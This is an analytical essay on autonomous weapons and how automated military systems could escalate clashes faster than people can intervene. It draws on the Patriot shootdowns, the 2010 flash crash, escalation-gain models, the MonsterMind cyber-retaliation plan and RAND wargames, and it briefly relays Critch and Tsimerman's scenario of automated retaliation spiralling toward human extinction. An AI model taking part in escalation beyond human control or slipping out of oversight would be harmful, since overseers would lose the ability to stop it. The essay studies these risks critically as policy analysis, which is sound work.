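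It is unclear how many such drones Russia has. On 3 July, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Kostenko, 2026) reported a claim by a Ukrainian commentator known as "Flash" that Russia had begun using them on a mass scale around Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine did not announce the first confirmed interception of one until six days later. By October, LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop the development", 2026) was describing a growing use of AI drones.

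McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely displace human targeting. Those incentives are real, but the National Guard's cables show that an army under heavy jamming can also spend money to keep its pilots in control. A shortage of pilots is more likely to push armies towards full autonomy, because cable-controlled drones still need pilots.

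### The Patriot shootdowns

The new drones have a short and poorly documented record of failure. The American Patriot air-defence system's failures are much better documented, because governments investigated them. Patriot's two attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 went wrong in different ways.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet with a two-man crew was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi missiles. As the jet descended, the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery also sent the jet an electronic request to identify itself and got no answer, possibly because the jet's transponder had lost power.

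The American soldiers had about a minute to decide. Everything on their screen indicated a missile coming straight at them, so they fired in self-defence, killing two airmen.

A British board of inquiry found that the rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles were far too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq might have. The crew's training had concentrated on recognising threats and done little to prepare them for false alarms. Their battery was also still waiting for its main communications equipment, so they had a poor picture of the wider airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited a little longer, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

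Ten days later, Patriot operators saw a ballistic missile on their screens that did not exist. According to Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered a battery to ready its launchers, meaning only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. People were formally in the loop here too, but they gave permission to fire without realising it.

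In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic, that its operators had been trained to trust the software, and that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. It recommended giving the operators more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, was more pessimistic. He argued that people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and that supervising one takes more training than operating a simpler weapon, though armies tend to assume it takes less.

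In the Tornado case, requiring another person to approve the launch might have made no difference if that person had looked at the same screen. A human check is most useful when the person has information the machine lacks, for example that a British squadron is due back in ten minutes.

These mistakes happened during a war and killed allies, who did not shoot back. In a tense peace, a similar mistake could bring down a rival's aircraft, and the rival would have to decide whether the shootdown was an accident.

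### Do machines make war easier to start?

Some argue that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines in place of soldiers, because they will expect smaller losses. A government that cares only about its own gains will attack if the chance of winning, multiplied by the value of winning, exceeds its expected losses from the war. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance of seizing something it values at 100, and expects losses equivalent to 60. Attacking is then worth 50 − 60 = −10. If robots cut the expected losses to 40, attacking is worth +10.

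But the defender can buy robots too. If its robots cut the attacker's chance of winning to 35 percent, attacking is worth 35 − 40, or −5, so the attacker again does better by not attacking. Robots can also make an ally's promise to intervene on the defender's side easier to believe, because the ally would lose less by fighting.

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a mathematical model of major powers confronting each other over a third country. It finds that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's prospects, reducing the economic cost of fighting, or increasing the political benefits. None of these effects is guaranteed, and each would only slightly increase the incentive for America's competitors to use force.

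The dissertation advises the United States to use technology mainly to improve its own chances of winning and to make mobilisation cheaper, because that makes its commitments more credible. It also studied Russian public opinion and found that, in its scenario, robotic technology had no significant effect on support for a military intervention, while moral arguments had the most influence. This is some evidence against the version of the cheap-war argument in which the public holds a government back until robots remove the risk to soldiers.

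A team at RAND is more sceptical still. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists lower costs of aggression among its six pathways. The others are shifts in the balance of power, preventive wars against a rising rival, social upheaval that leaders try to deflect abroad, accidents, and bad advice from decision-support systems.

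The war in Ukraine is a reason to doubt that fighting with robots keeps casualties low. Drones now carry out nearly all strikes there, and the war has still killed or wounded hundreds of thousands of soldiers. Drone pilots can fight from cellars, but other soldiers still have to hold the trenches, and enemy drones target both. An attacker with robots could expect to lose few soldiers mainly against an opponent that had few robots of its own.

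Governments decide whether to go to war based on the losses they expect, and those expectations can be wrong. Russia's leaders appear to have expected a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022. A government that watches a few successful demonstrations of autonomous weapons could also underestimate the losses a war would bring.

Burdette and his colleagues conclude that none of the six pathways is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight add further protection. These are good reasons to doubt that cheap robots alone would cause a great-power war. They are less reassuring about small attacks, and delegation would weaken human oversight.

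### What happens when someone shoots down a drone

If uncrewed systems make governments more willing to take risks, they may also lead governments to react less strongly to losses. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump said "We had nobody in the drone," and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of an airstrike.

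Such pairs of cases are suggestive, but they differ in many ways besides the presence of a pilot. To isolate that difference, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same crisis several times in *Wargame of Drones*. He recruited 28 people with military experience, about half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team acted as American military planners in a dispute between two invented countries, the US ally Dakastan and its hostile neighbour Katunia. Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the teams had 30 minutes to propose a response.

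Four of the teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board were dead. Everything else in the scenario was identical.

| | Drone lost | Crewed aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 4 | 3 |
| Proposed military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned to send forces to the wreck | 1, "if easy" | 2 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions, fighter escorts for future flights or a show of force near the border. One participant jokingly suggested sending Katunia a bill, and another said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In the other games, an Army colonel announced that "the gloves are off". Two of those teams wanted to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

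If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams had been inclined to strike anyway, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group one time in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

Lin-Greenberg therefore also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from doing nothing to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they, too, chose milder responses when the lost aircraft was a drone. Their responses were milder even compared with cases where the pilot had been rescued or captured, so crew deaths do not explain the whole difference.

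The participants still cared about losing a drone. Three of the four drone teams worried about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to fade if repeated losses damage a country's ability to fight, which would happen sooner to a country with a small fleet. All his participants were American, none played a head of government, and Katunia's moves were scripted.

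Shooting down a drone is also safer if it draws little retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg reports another wargame in which players were more willing to do so. Governments are also more willing to send drones into disputed areas. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg has since described this as a moral hazard that leads to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts.

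Whether drones make a large war more or less likely then depends on how many incidents occur and how likely each one is to escalate. Suppose a dispute produces two incidents a year with crewed aircraft, and each has a 5 percent chance of growing into something serious, for a total risk of about 10 percent a year. If drones cut the chance per incident to 1 percent but raise the number of incidents to five, the risk falls to about 5 percent. With 20 incidents, it rises to about 18 percent. Lin-Greenberg's experiments are good evidence that drones lower the chance that an incident escalates, but nobody has a good estimate of how many incidents there would be with drones.

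His findings apply to the loss of a machine, not to what an autonomous weapon might do to people. If a drone picks the wrong target and sinks a patrol boat, killing the 20 sailors on board, the absence of a pilot on the other side won't calm anyone. It might even make things worse, since the attacker cannot point to a soldier who made a mistake. The restraint in the games also came from people who had half an hour to discuss their response, while two automated forces would show restraint only if they were programmed to.

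### More weapons for each operator

A pilot who has to steer each drone can fly only one at a time, which limits how much damage one person can do and how fast. Autonomy removes that limit. No one had to fly the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut once they were on their way, and the same instruction could in principle have gone to a thousand.

Human approval quickly becomes the bottleneck. If an operator needs one minute to check a target properly, they can check 60 an hour. Suppose they supervise 200 drones, each of which finds one possible target an hour. They can then spend 18 seconds on each target or leave 140 targets unchecked. A commander who wants full use of the drones must add operators, accept worse checks or drop the checks. Commanders are likely to accept worse checks, because the weapon still officially has a human in the loop.

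Large numbers of identical weapons also make the same mistakes. Soldiers misjudge things in different ways, so a confusing sight may fool one but not another. If 1,000 drones run the same software and one misidentifies an object, the rest probably will too. Scharre warned about this in 2016 when comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. Defenders can exploit it with dummy targets, one of the countermeasures LB.ua discusses, and the attacker then only wastes drones. But if the software mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, the error will recur wherever there are ambulances.

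### Faster losses

Autonomy makes large forces more attractive because a military no longer needs a pilot for every aircraft. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI to field larger forces. *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, a ScienceBlog account of RAND's work, gives an example in which 950 cheap drones defeat 300 autonomous fighter jets, even though each jet is nine times as good as a drone.

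The arithmetic follows a formula that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked on around the time of the First World War. If every unit can shoot at every enemy unit, a side's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger side both fires more shots and takes more shots to destroy. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500.

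The same formula gives the losses if both sides fight to the end. The number of drones left is the square root of the difference, or about 304. The winner loses 646 aircraft and the loser all 300, together about three quarters of the aircraft that took off. Real forces usually retreat long before that, partly because people don't want to die, but machines will keep fighting for as long as they are instructed to.

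In this model, speeding up both sides shortens the battle without changing its result. If both sides find and hit targets ten times as fast, they lose the same number of aircraft in a tenth of the time. A ten-hour battle is over in one hour, possibly before either government has found out what started it or whether the other side wants to stop.

Neither side has lost a pilot at that point, so we might expect restraint based on Lin-Greenberg's wargames. But he also expects restraint to fail when losses threaten a country's ability to fight. The side with no aircraft left faces that threat within an hour, and its leaders must decide whether to use their remaining weapons before the enemy can destroy those too.

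## The 2010 stock market crash as a model of runaway automation

Writers who warn of a flash war usually point to the stock market because they lack a military example. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Computers did much of the trading. This "flash crash" is unusually easy to study because exchanges record every trade.

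### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate American markets, published a joint report on the crash that autumn. According to MarketWatch's summary, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), traders were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. Orders waiting to buy the E-mini, an electronically traded contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

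At 2:32 an investment company, which journalists later identified as Waddell & Reed, began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program sold all the contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier large sale, carried out partly by hand, the company had needed more than five hours to sell that many.

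Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and avoid holding much at once. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then, from 2:41, sold about 2,000 of them. Few long-term investors wanted to buy, so the fast traders began buying and reselling contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

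The selling program measured only volume, so this passing back and forth made it sell faster. The E-mini fell about 3 percent in the four minutes after 2:41 and another 1.7 percent in the next 15 seconds. By then, unfilled buy orders had dropped to $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, the safeguard activates when waiting orders would push the price more than 6 index points, or about half a percent, at once. During the pause, traders could still submit, change or cancel orders. The exchange then restarted the market with an auction, as it does every morning. The price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its earlier level.

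As the E-mini began to recover, the trouble spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. So many firms stopped or reduced their trading at once that some shares had no real buyers left. The only remaining offers were placeholders at absurd prices, which dealers had posted because the rules required them to quote something.

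Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within four minutes, and an Apple share briefly traded for almost $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled all of these trades after the market closed.

### What economists still dispute

The regulators identified the large sale as the trigger, but it seems too small to have caused such a fall by itself. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) estimate in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* that a sale of that size should have lowered prices by 0.61 percent. Prices actually fell by 5.12 percent.

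Their best explanation for the gap is the speed of the sale. The company sold about 15 times as fast as was normal for such a large order, and in one model of trading, the temporary effect on the price is proportional to the speed. Fifteen times 0.61 percent is about 9 percent, which is more than enough to explain the gap. But the 0.61 percent comes from ordinary sales, most of them spread over a few days, so neither number is very reliable for a sale that took 20 minutes.

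Haste could also explain why the price recovered while the program was still selling. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the low point and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery. In the model, very fast selling makes other traders suspect that the seller has terrible news. When no news arrives, they start buying again even though the selling continues.

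Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They found that the 16 most active high-frequency trading accounts responded to price changes during the crash much as they had on the previous days, although many popular explanations blame high-frequency traders for the crash. Together with slower middlemen, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order to sell 75,000. The fast traders probably made the fall worse by selling 2,000 contracts on the way down, but this was normal for them.

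American prosecutors blamed Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London who placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, is illegal because it misleads other traders about how many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020), and a judge gave him a year of home detention. His spoofing "may have contributed" to the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

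In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They studied the E-mini's order book, the list of waiting offers, millisecond by millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on what happened next. They consider the regulators' explanation consistent with the data.

Another possibility is that the links between markets failed. Traders normally keep prices in line across markets by buying where something is cheaper and selling where it is more expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The flash crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this activity broke down, which would have left the large seller dependent on the few buyers in its own market. At the worst point, the E-mini was on sale for over 1 percent less than buyers were offering for a fund that tracks the same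 index. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that this cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and adds that the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

These explanations are compatible. The evidence is strongest for the size and speed of the sale, and most of the dispute is about what turned a large sale into a crash.

### How programs that followed their instructions made a crash

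The crash resulted from a bad interaction between programs that were following their instructions. Waddell & Reed's program sold the share of volume it was supposed to sell, the fast traders kept their holdings small, and the firms' systems stopped when prices passed the limits their owners had set. Apart from Sarao's fake orders, none of this required anyone to misuse a program.

The 9 percent rule can make such an interaction unstable. Suppose every contract the program sells changes hands *k* times in the following minute before somebody keeps it. That adds *k* to the volume, and the program sells 9 percent of that, so each contract sold leads it to sell another 0.09 × *k* a minute later. If *k* is 5, the extra selling shrinks by more than half every minute and soon dies out. If *k* is 12, it grows by 8 percent a minute until the program has nothing left to sell.

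The dividing line is at about 11, and the seller doesn't control which side of it the market is on. The same program could work safely for years and become dangerous on the day other firms' programs started passing contracts around more often. Testing it alone would not reveal the problem. (The values of *k* are invented, and nobody has shown that the real market crossed this line.)

Nobody could see the whole market either. Aldrich and colleagues found that one public data feed reported trades in the index fund with a growing delay that reached 90 seconds. Firms whose systems had stopped had to work out whether the prices they saw were real, and some feared a catastrophic event they hadn't yet heard about. A commander whose screens suddenly showed attacks along an entire border would also have to work out whether they were real, with less time to do it.

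When the automatic systems stopped, some firms went back to trading by hand. Volume had risen almost tenfold, so their staff could follow only some of the shares they normally traded. Any military that relies on humans to step in when its machines run into trouble is likely to face the same problem of people taking over just when the job is too big for them.

Somebody at the company had time to switch off the selling program, though, because it ran for 13 minutes before the price reached its low. Only the last part of the fall was clearly too fast for people to react to, and by then the damage depended on what the programs did. A human supervisor would have had to recognise the danger earlier, when the fall still looked like an ordinary market decline.

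### Where a war would be more dangerous

The exchange could halt all trading in E-mini futures at once because every trade went through its computers. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, proposes a military equivalent, but this would need a treaty because rival armies share no such system.

Even in markets, a central authority has to set the right limits in advance. The United States already had circuit breakers that could halt the whole stock market, but none of them went off that day. Regulators then added circuit breakers that stopped trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five. According to a 2012 article published by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, such reforms should help, but a different catalyst could still cause another flash crash.

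It is also uncertain whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Shortly after the pause, delayed trades in the index fund began to be labeled as late. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that buyers may have returned because they could now tell which prices were out of date, but call this idea preliminary. If they are right, a pause between two armies would do little good unless each side also got reliable information about what the other was doing.

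The paper on flash war also says that human intervention made the crash worse because investors sold as prices fell, but this is only partly fair. Many of the late sales in individual shares came from stop-loss orders, which investors place in advance and which take effect automatically when a price drops far enough. Buyers came back to those shares after people had time to check their data, so human judgement seems to have helped the recovery.

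Recovery is much easier in a market than in a military conflict. When a share price suddenly falls, bargain hunters buy the share and push its price back up. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at ridiculous prices. A navy cannot undo the loss of a ship. The loss gives it more reason to fight, and its enemy may see a chance to defeat it.

An army trying to destroy its enemy's ability to fight has a much stronger motive to deceive the other side's software than Sarao had, since he wanted to make money from other traders. No court can punish the army for trying. False information made prices crash briefly again in 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House.

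Investigators would also know far less after a military clash. The American regulators had detailed trading records, yet they took almost five months to publish their explanation, which economists still dispute. After an exchange of missiles, the enemy would hold half of the records, and leaders might have only a few hours to decide whether the exchange had been an accident.

### Where a war would be less dangerous

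Weapons run out, whereas the fast traders could trade 27,000 contracts in seconds because they kept passing the same ones among themselves. A crew can fire each missile only once, so two warships with 50 missiles each can launch at most 100 between them, however their software responds.

A missile can also take longer to reach its target than the E-mini took to plunge, but the delay helps only if the other side waits to see what the missile does. Software that responds to the launch instead of the impact could fire back within seconds, and both sides might empty their launchers before any missile hit.

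Stopping would also affect a battle differently from a market. In the 2010 crash, each firm that stopped trading left sellers with fewer buyers, which made the crash worse. An automated force that stops firing usually gives the other side less to respond to, so even a pause on one side could slow an exchange. But commanders would be less willing than traders to build pauses into their own systems, because a warship that stops firing may be sunk, while a firm that stops trading loses some profit at worst.

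The crash was also fairly mild for a disaster. *Preventing a flash war* says the Dow Jones index fell over 9 percent in five minutes, but that figure includes losses from earlier in the day. Even during the worst 20 minutes, more than 98 percent of the shares traded were sold within 10 percent of their price at 2:40, and the main indices closed about 3 percent down.

The 2010 crash is a closer model for a clash between automated computer networks than for a battle between fleets, because limited ammunition and distance do little to slow an exchange of cyberattacks.

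## How automated forces could escalate a clash before people can stop it

### The steps of a flash war

Suppose two rival navies each have a group of armed, uncrewed boats in disputed waters, and the groups are 2 km apart. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about seven seconds, so both navies have programmed their boats to return fire without waiting for approval.

A flash war between them would need a trigger. One boat's software might mistake a flock of birds for an attacking drone, fire at it, and accidentally hit a boat on the other side. A deliberate act, such as a warning shot, could also be the trigger.

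The second navy's boats return fire within seconds. The first navy's boats are also instructed to return fire, so they shoot back. Each side is then responding to the other's latest attack, and the exchange continues even though the first attack was a mistake.

Meanwhile, officers on both sides see screens full of alarms. They have to find out whether the attack is real, decide what to do and get an order through to the boats, possibly over a radio link that the enemy is jamming. The shooting continues until they manage this or one side runs out of boats or ammunition, unless it dies down by itself because each response is weaker than the attack before it.

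No machine in this example decides to start a war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes escalation that no AI chose, in which machines and people react to each other under pressure and with incomplete information.

### How fast a clash could grow

In a simple model, the outcome of a clash depends on each side's response gain, which is the strength of its response relative to the attack it is answering. If both sides have a gain of 1.2, a number invented for illustration, the response to the first attack is 1.2 times as strong as that attack, and the other side's reply is 1.44 times as strong. Each round trip, meaning one response from each side, therefore multiplies the force by 1.44.

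If a round trip takes 20 seconds, 15 of them fit into five minutes. By then the force has grown to about 237 times the first shot (1.44¹⁵). With a gain of 0.9 on both sides, it shrinks to about 4 percent of the first shot in the same time.

| Gain of each side | After 1 minute | After 3 minutes | After 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 17 |
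| 1.2 | 3.0 | 27 | 237 |

Speed matters because people need time to step in. If they need five minutes, 15 round trips of 20 seconds each are complete before they act. If each round trip takes two minutes, only two are complete, and the force used has roughly doubled. But speed is harmless if the gain is below 1, because each round then uses less force than the last, and a faster exchange dies out sooner.

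The gain determines whether a clash grows, and speed determines how far it grows before people act, but stocks of weapons set the upper limit. If a side has only enough launchers to fire 100 times its opening salvo at once, it reaches that limit in about 13 round trips, or a little over four minutes. A limit on total ammunition takes effect earlier. A side that owns 100 missiles and opens with one has fired 85 before its tenth answer, which calls for 38 more when only 15 are left.

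Bigger stocks delay the end of the clash only slightly, because the growth is exponential. Doubling the number of launchers adds less than 40 seconds. But bigger stocks make the clash much more destructive, and drones are cheap enough for armies to build very large ones. Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites a forecast of more than 4.5 million for 2025. An army uses up most of its drones as they arrive, so it could never launch a year's output at once, but it could still have far more ready to fire than a warship with 50 missiles.

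The two sides can have different gains, and the clash grows only if those gains multiplied together exceed 1. If one side has a gain of 1.2, the other can stop the growth by keeping its own below about 0.83. Even then, the exchange can die out slowly. With gains of 1.2 and 0.8, the side with the lower gain absorbs a total of 30 times the first shot.

The model leaves out damage. A sunken boat cannot return fire, so a clash might end early if the first exchanges destroy most of one side's force. But that possibility also gives each side a reason to hit as hard as possible at the start, which raises the gain.

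### Why the gain might be above 1

A side can have a gain above 1 without meaning to. If a navy wants to answer exactly in kind, but its sensors overestimate every attack by 20 percent, its gain is 1.2. Poor coordination has the same effect. If two boats detect the same shot and each answers with only 60 percent of the shot's force, their combined response is 1.2 times as strong as the shot.

Commanders might also choose a high gain because a heavy response is supposed to discourage the next attack. This can work against people, who may decide that continuing isn't worth it, but software instructed to return fire just responds with more fire.

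Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine how politics could make automated retaliation more aggressive. Millions of drones guard disputed borders, and governments program "red lines" into them. During negotiations, leaders tighten these rules to look tough. The automatic policies start out small in scope, but their counter-attacks are "overly zealous", so each one crosses another of the other side's red lines. Leaders who want to undo this find it technically difficult, and their own voters see it as weakness. Eventually the fighting kills almost everyone.

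Critch and Tsimerman offer this story as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. The early part is fairly believable, since leaders like to look tough. The end requires a gain that stays above 1 across many countries, and stocks that last while the people who would replenish them are dying. Critch and Tsimerman address the problem of stocks by assuming that robots have already taken over much of mining and manufacturing.

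### Drones and ships at close range

How quickly two forces can exchange fire depends mostly on the distance between them. The figures below assume that missiles fly at 300 metres per second, software takes three seconds to respond after each hit, and both sides have a gain of 1.2.

| Distance | Flight time | Complete round trips in five minutes | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 7 seconds | 15 | 237 times |
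| 30 km | 100 seconds | 1 | 1.44 times |
| 200 km | 11 minutes | 0 | None |

A flash war between ships or drones is most plausible where rivals operate very close together in peacetime, as they do in the South China Sea. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) describes a wargame of such a clash that Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, ran with Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution. In the game, set in 2030, an American carrier group supports the Philippines against Chinese incursions, and both powers deploy large numbers of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft.

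The existing rules for avoiding collisions fit uncrewed craft badly. Some require precautions that an uncrewed boat cannot take, such as posting a lookout, while others cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. Striking first has been an advantage in naval warfare, and Chinese doctrine emphasises it, so neither side would want to wait long to find out what an approaching boat was doing.

The experts who played the game concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own uncrewed craft even if China ignored them. Shugart argues that they would give up little, because the United States would probably program its craft that way anyway. The model offers some support for this advice, because rules that lower one side's gain enough can stop a spiral without the other side's agreement.

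Incidents that could trigger escalation are common. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for more than a week. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea. Neither incident led to shooting, but people decided how to respond in both.

Deception would add more triggers for escalation. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that using autonomous boats to deceive an enemy could be destabilising in the South China Sea. Software authorised to respond to attacks may respond to a convincing decoy as if it were a real attack.

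### Missile defence

Defensive systems, the automatic weapons that armed forces have used longest, contribute little to a spiral. An interceptor destroys an incoming missile but not the ship that launched it, so the other side has no new attack to answer. In the model, a purely defensive system has a gain of zero. A 2020 article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation also rates the risk of escalation from such systems as relatively low when a person can intervene, although the systems might shoot down an airliner by mistake.

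A mistake of this kind could still trigger escalation. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Vox journalist Keating (2026) describes a Hoover Institution wargame in which he played a senior Chinese general during a crisis over Taiwan. His side thought it was being cautious, but an AI-enabled system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of the people aboard. American politicians demanded revenge, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the US and China came close to all-out war.

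Hoover's designers wrote the malfunction into the script, so the game provides no evidence about how often such systems fail. Everything after the malfunction happened at human speed, over days. The more realistic danger from missile defence may be that a machine causes an incident which people then escalate.

Defence can also turn into attack when interceptors run low. A ship with 60 interceptors that fires two at each incoming missile can engage at most 30 missiles, so its captain has a strong reason to destroy the enemy's launchers before they fire again. If the navy lets software attack the launchers too, the ship's gain is no longer zero, even though the crew still regards the system as defensive.

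### Automatic cyber retaliation

Distance gives people no extra time to decide in cyberspace, because data crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second. The Sasakawa article predicts that defenders will leave people out of the loop, because the defence would fail if it waited for a human decision. As with missiles, blocking an attack is different from striking back. Software that only blocks malicious traffic has a gain of zero, however fast it is.

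MonsterMind, a National Security Agency program, is the best-known plan to automate cyber counterattacks. It came to light in 2014, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency, described it to *Wired*. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, the software would look for signs of a foreign attack in internet traffic patterns and then counterattack.

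Snowden's main objection was that automatic retaliation could hit the wrong country. Attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, so someone in China could make an attack look Russian and the United States would end up striking back at Russia, as SecurityWeek reported. If each automatic response has a 10 percent chance of hitting the wrong country, the chance that at least one of ten will is about 65 percent. A country hit by mistake would then join the clash if it also retaliated automatically. The model above has only two sides, so it leaves out this way a clash could spread.

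*Wired* saw some of the leaked documents, but Techdirt's *Snowden* (2014) presents the magazine's account of the program as Snowden's own explanation, so it is hard to tell how much of that account the documents confirm. The news reports described the program as planned or under development. It isn't publicly known whether the agency ever gave it the ability to retaliate.

The need for preparation would also limit a cyber spiral, because the more damaging kinds of automatic retaliation can use only what people have prepared in advance. Flooding a website with traffic takes little preparation, but attackers may spend months getting into a power company's network, and the company may fix the weakness they used after a single attack. The spiral might therefore use up its most serious attacks in seconds and then subside. The greater danger is that those attacks would black out a city or blind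 a military headquarters, and that the victim would respond with missiles.

### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and eight colleagues at RAND examined how people would handle such machines in a crisis. In their scenario, China dominates East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea try to counterbalance it, and all four countries have AI and autonomous systems. They asked whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines make decisions that fast.

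In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account of the wargame, after China announced that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough. American and Japanese ships then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their missile defences in fully autonomous mode, and China only watched.

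Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans were bewildered, and the blockade failed. China then began attacking shipping with submarines and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The allies lost patience and sank a crewed Chinese submarine.

These were the first deaths in the game. "It was a different game after that," Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China launched an all-out missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus, causing damage and casualties. The allies withdrew out of range and China declared victory. If the game had continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's carriers.

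The players also signalled resolve by setting their machines to act with more autonomy, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. This is worrying because it removes people from decisions when a crisis is most tense. It may also fail as a signal, since a rival cannot see how the other side's software is configured.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". But the moves are better evidence that misunderstanding caused the escalation than that speed did. The Americans could not work out the purpose of the one-ship blockade. China may have considered attacking uncrewed targets a low-risk way to apply pressure, which fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that drones make small clashes more frequent. The allies themselves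 decided to sink the submarine.

According to RAND, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and nobody dies when a machine is lost. The United States and Japan operated roughly this way, while China left many decisions to AI and had its sailors in the line of fire. But the allies' safer approach left them reacting to China's moves, so a military that cared mainly about winning might wrongly conclude that China's approach was better.

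RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. In the model, one side can therefore lower its gain without the other side's software detecting the change. The wargame is weak evidence for this because it was a single game in which people had to imagine what future machines would do.

### CSIS's games

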